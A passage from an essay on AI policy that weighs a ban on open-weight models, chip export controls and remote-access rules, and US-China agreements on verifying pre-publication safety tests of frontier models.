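Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A US ban could make American hosting sites remove a model and American companies stop using it, but it couldn't delete copies in other countries or on private computers. Amodei similarly objects that people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, so a ban on business use would mostly stop harmless work.

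A ban might still serve other aims. Some officials fear that US companies will come to depend on Chinese models, and a ban on business use would address that. It would not protect against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, because a developer needs large numbers of them to train its next model. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with half the chips it wants would reach that result roughly eight months late. It could make up some of that time by training for longer or renting chips abroad. The Trump administration tightened its rules on remote access to advanced US chips on 16 November, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Chip controls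 can put a developer further behind on future models, but they do little about models people already have.

A government can also regulate developers in its own territory before they publish. The US could require an American company to pass a safety test first, and China could do the same for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Neither could impose such a test on the other's companies.

### Agreement between states

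Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Agreement on hacking seems harder, because both governments use it for espionage.

Governments could easily check part of an agreement that covered only the most dangerous models, because companies publish weights openly, while a government can hide a training run or a stolen model. But publication can't be undone, and punishing the company afterwards would only discourage later violations. The two governments would therefore have to agree on pre-publication tests, and each would need a way to check that the other was testing honestly. That might mean sharing test methods or letting foreign evaluators study a model on its developer's servers without taking a copy.
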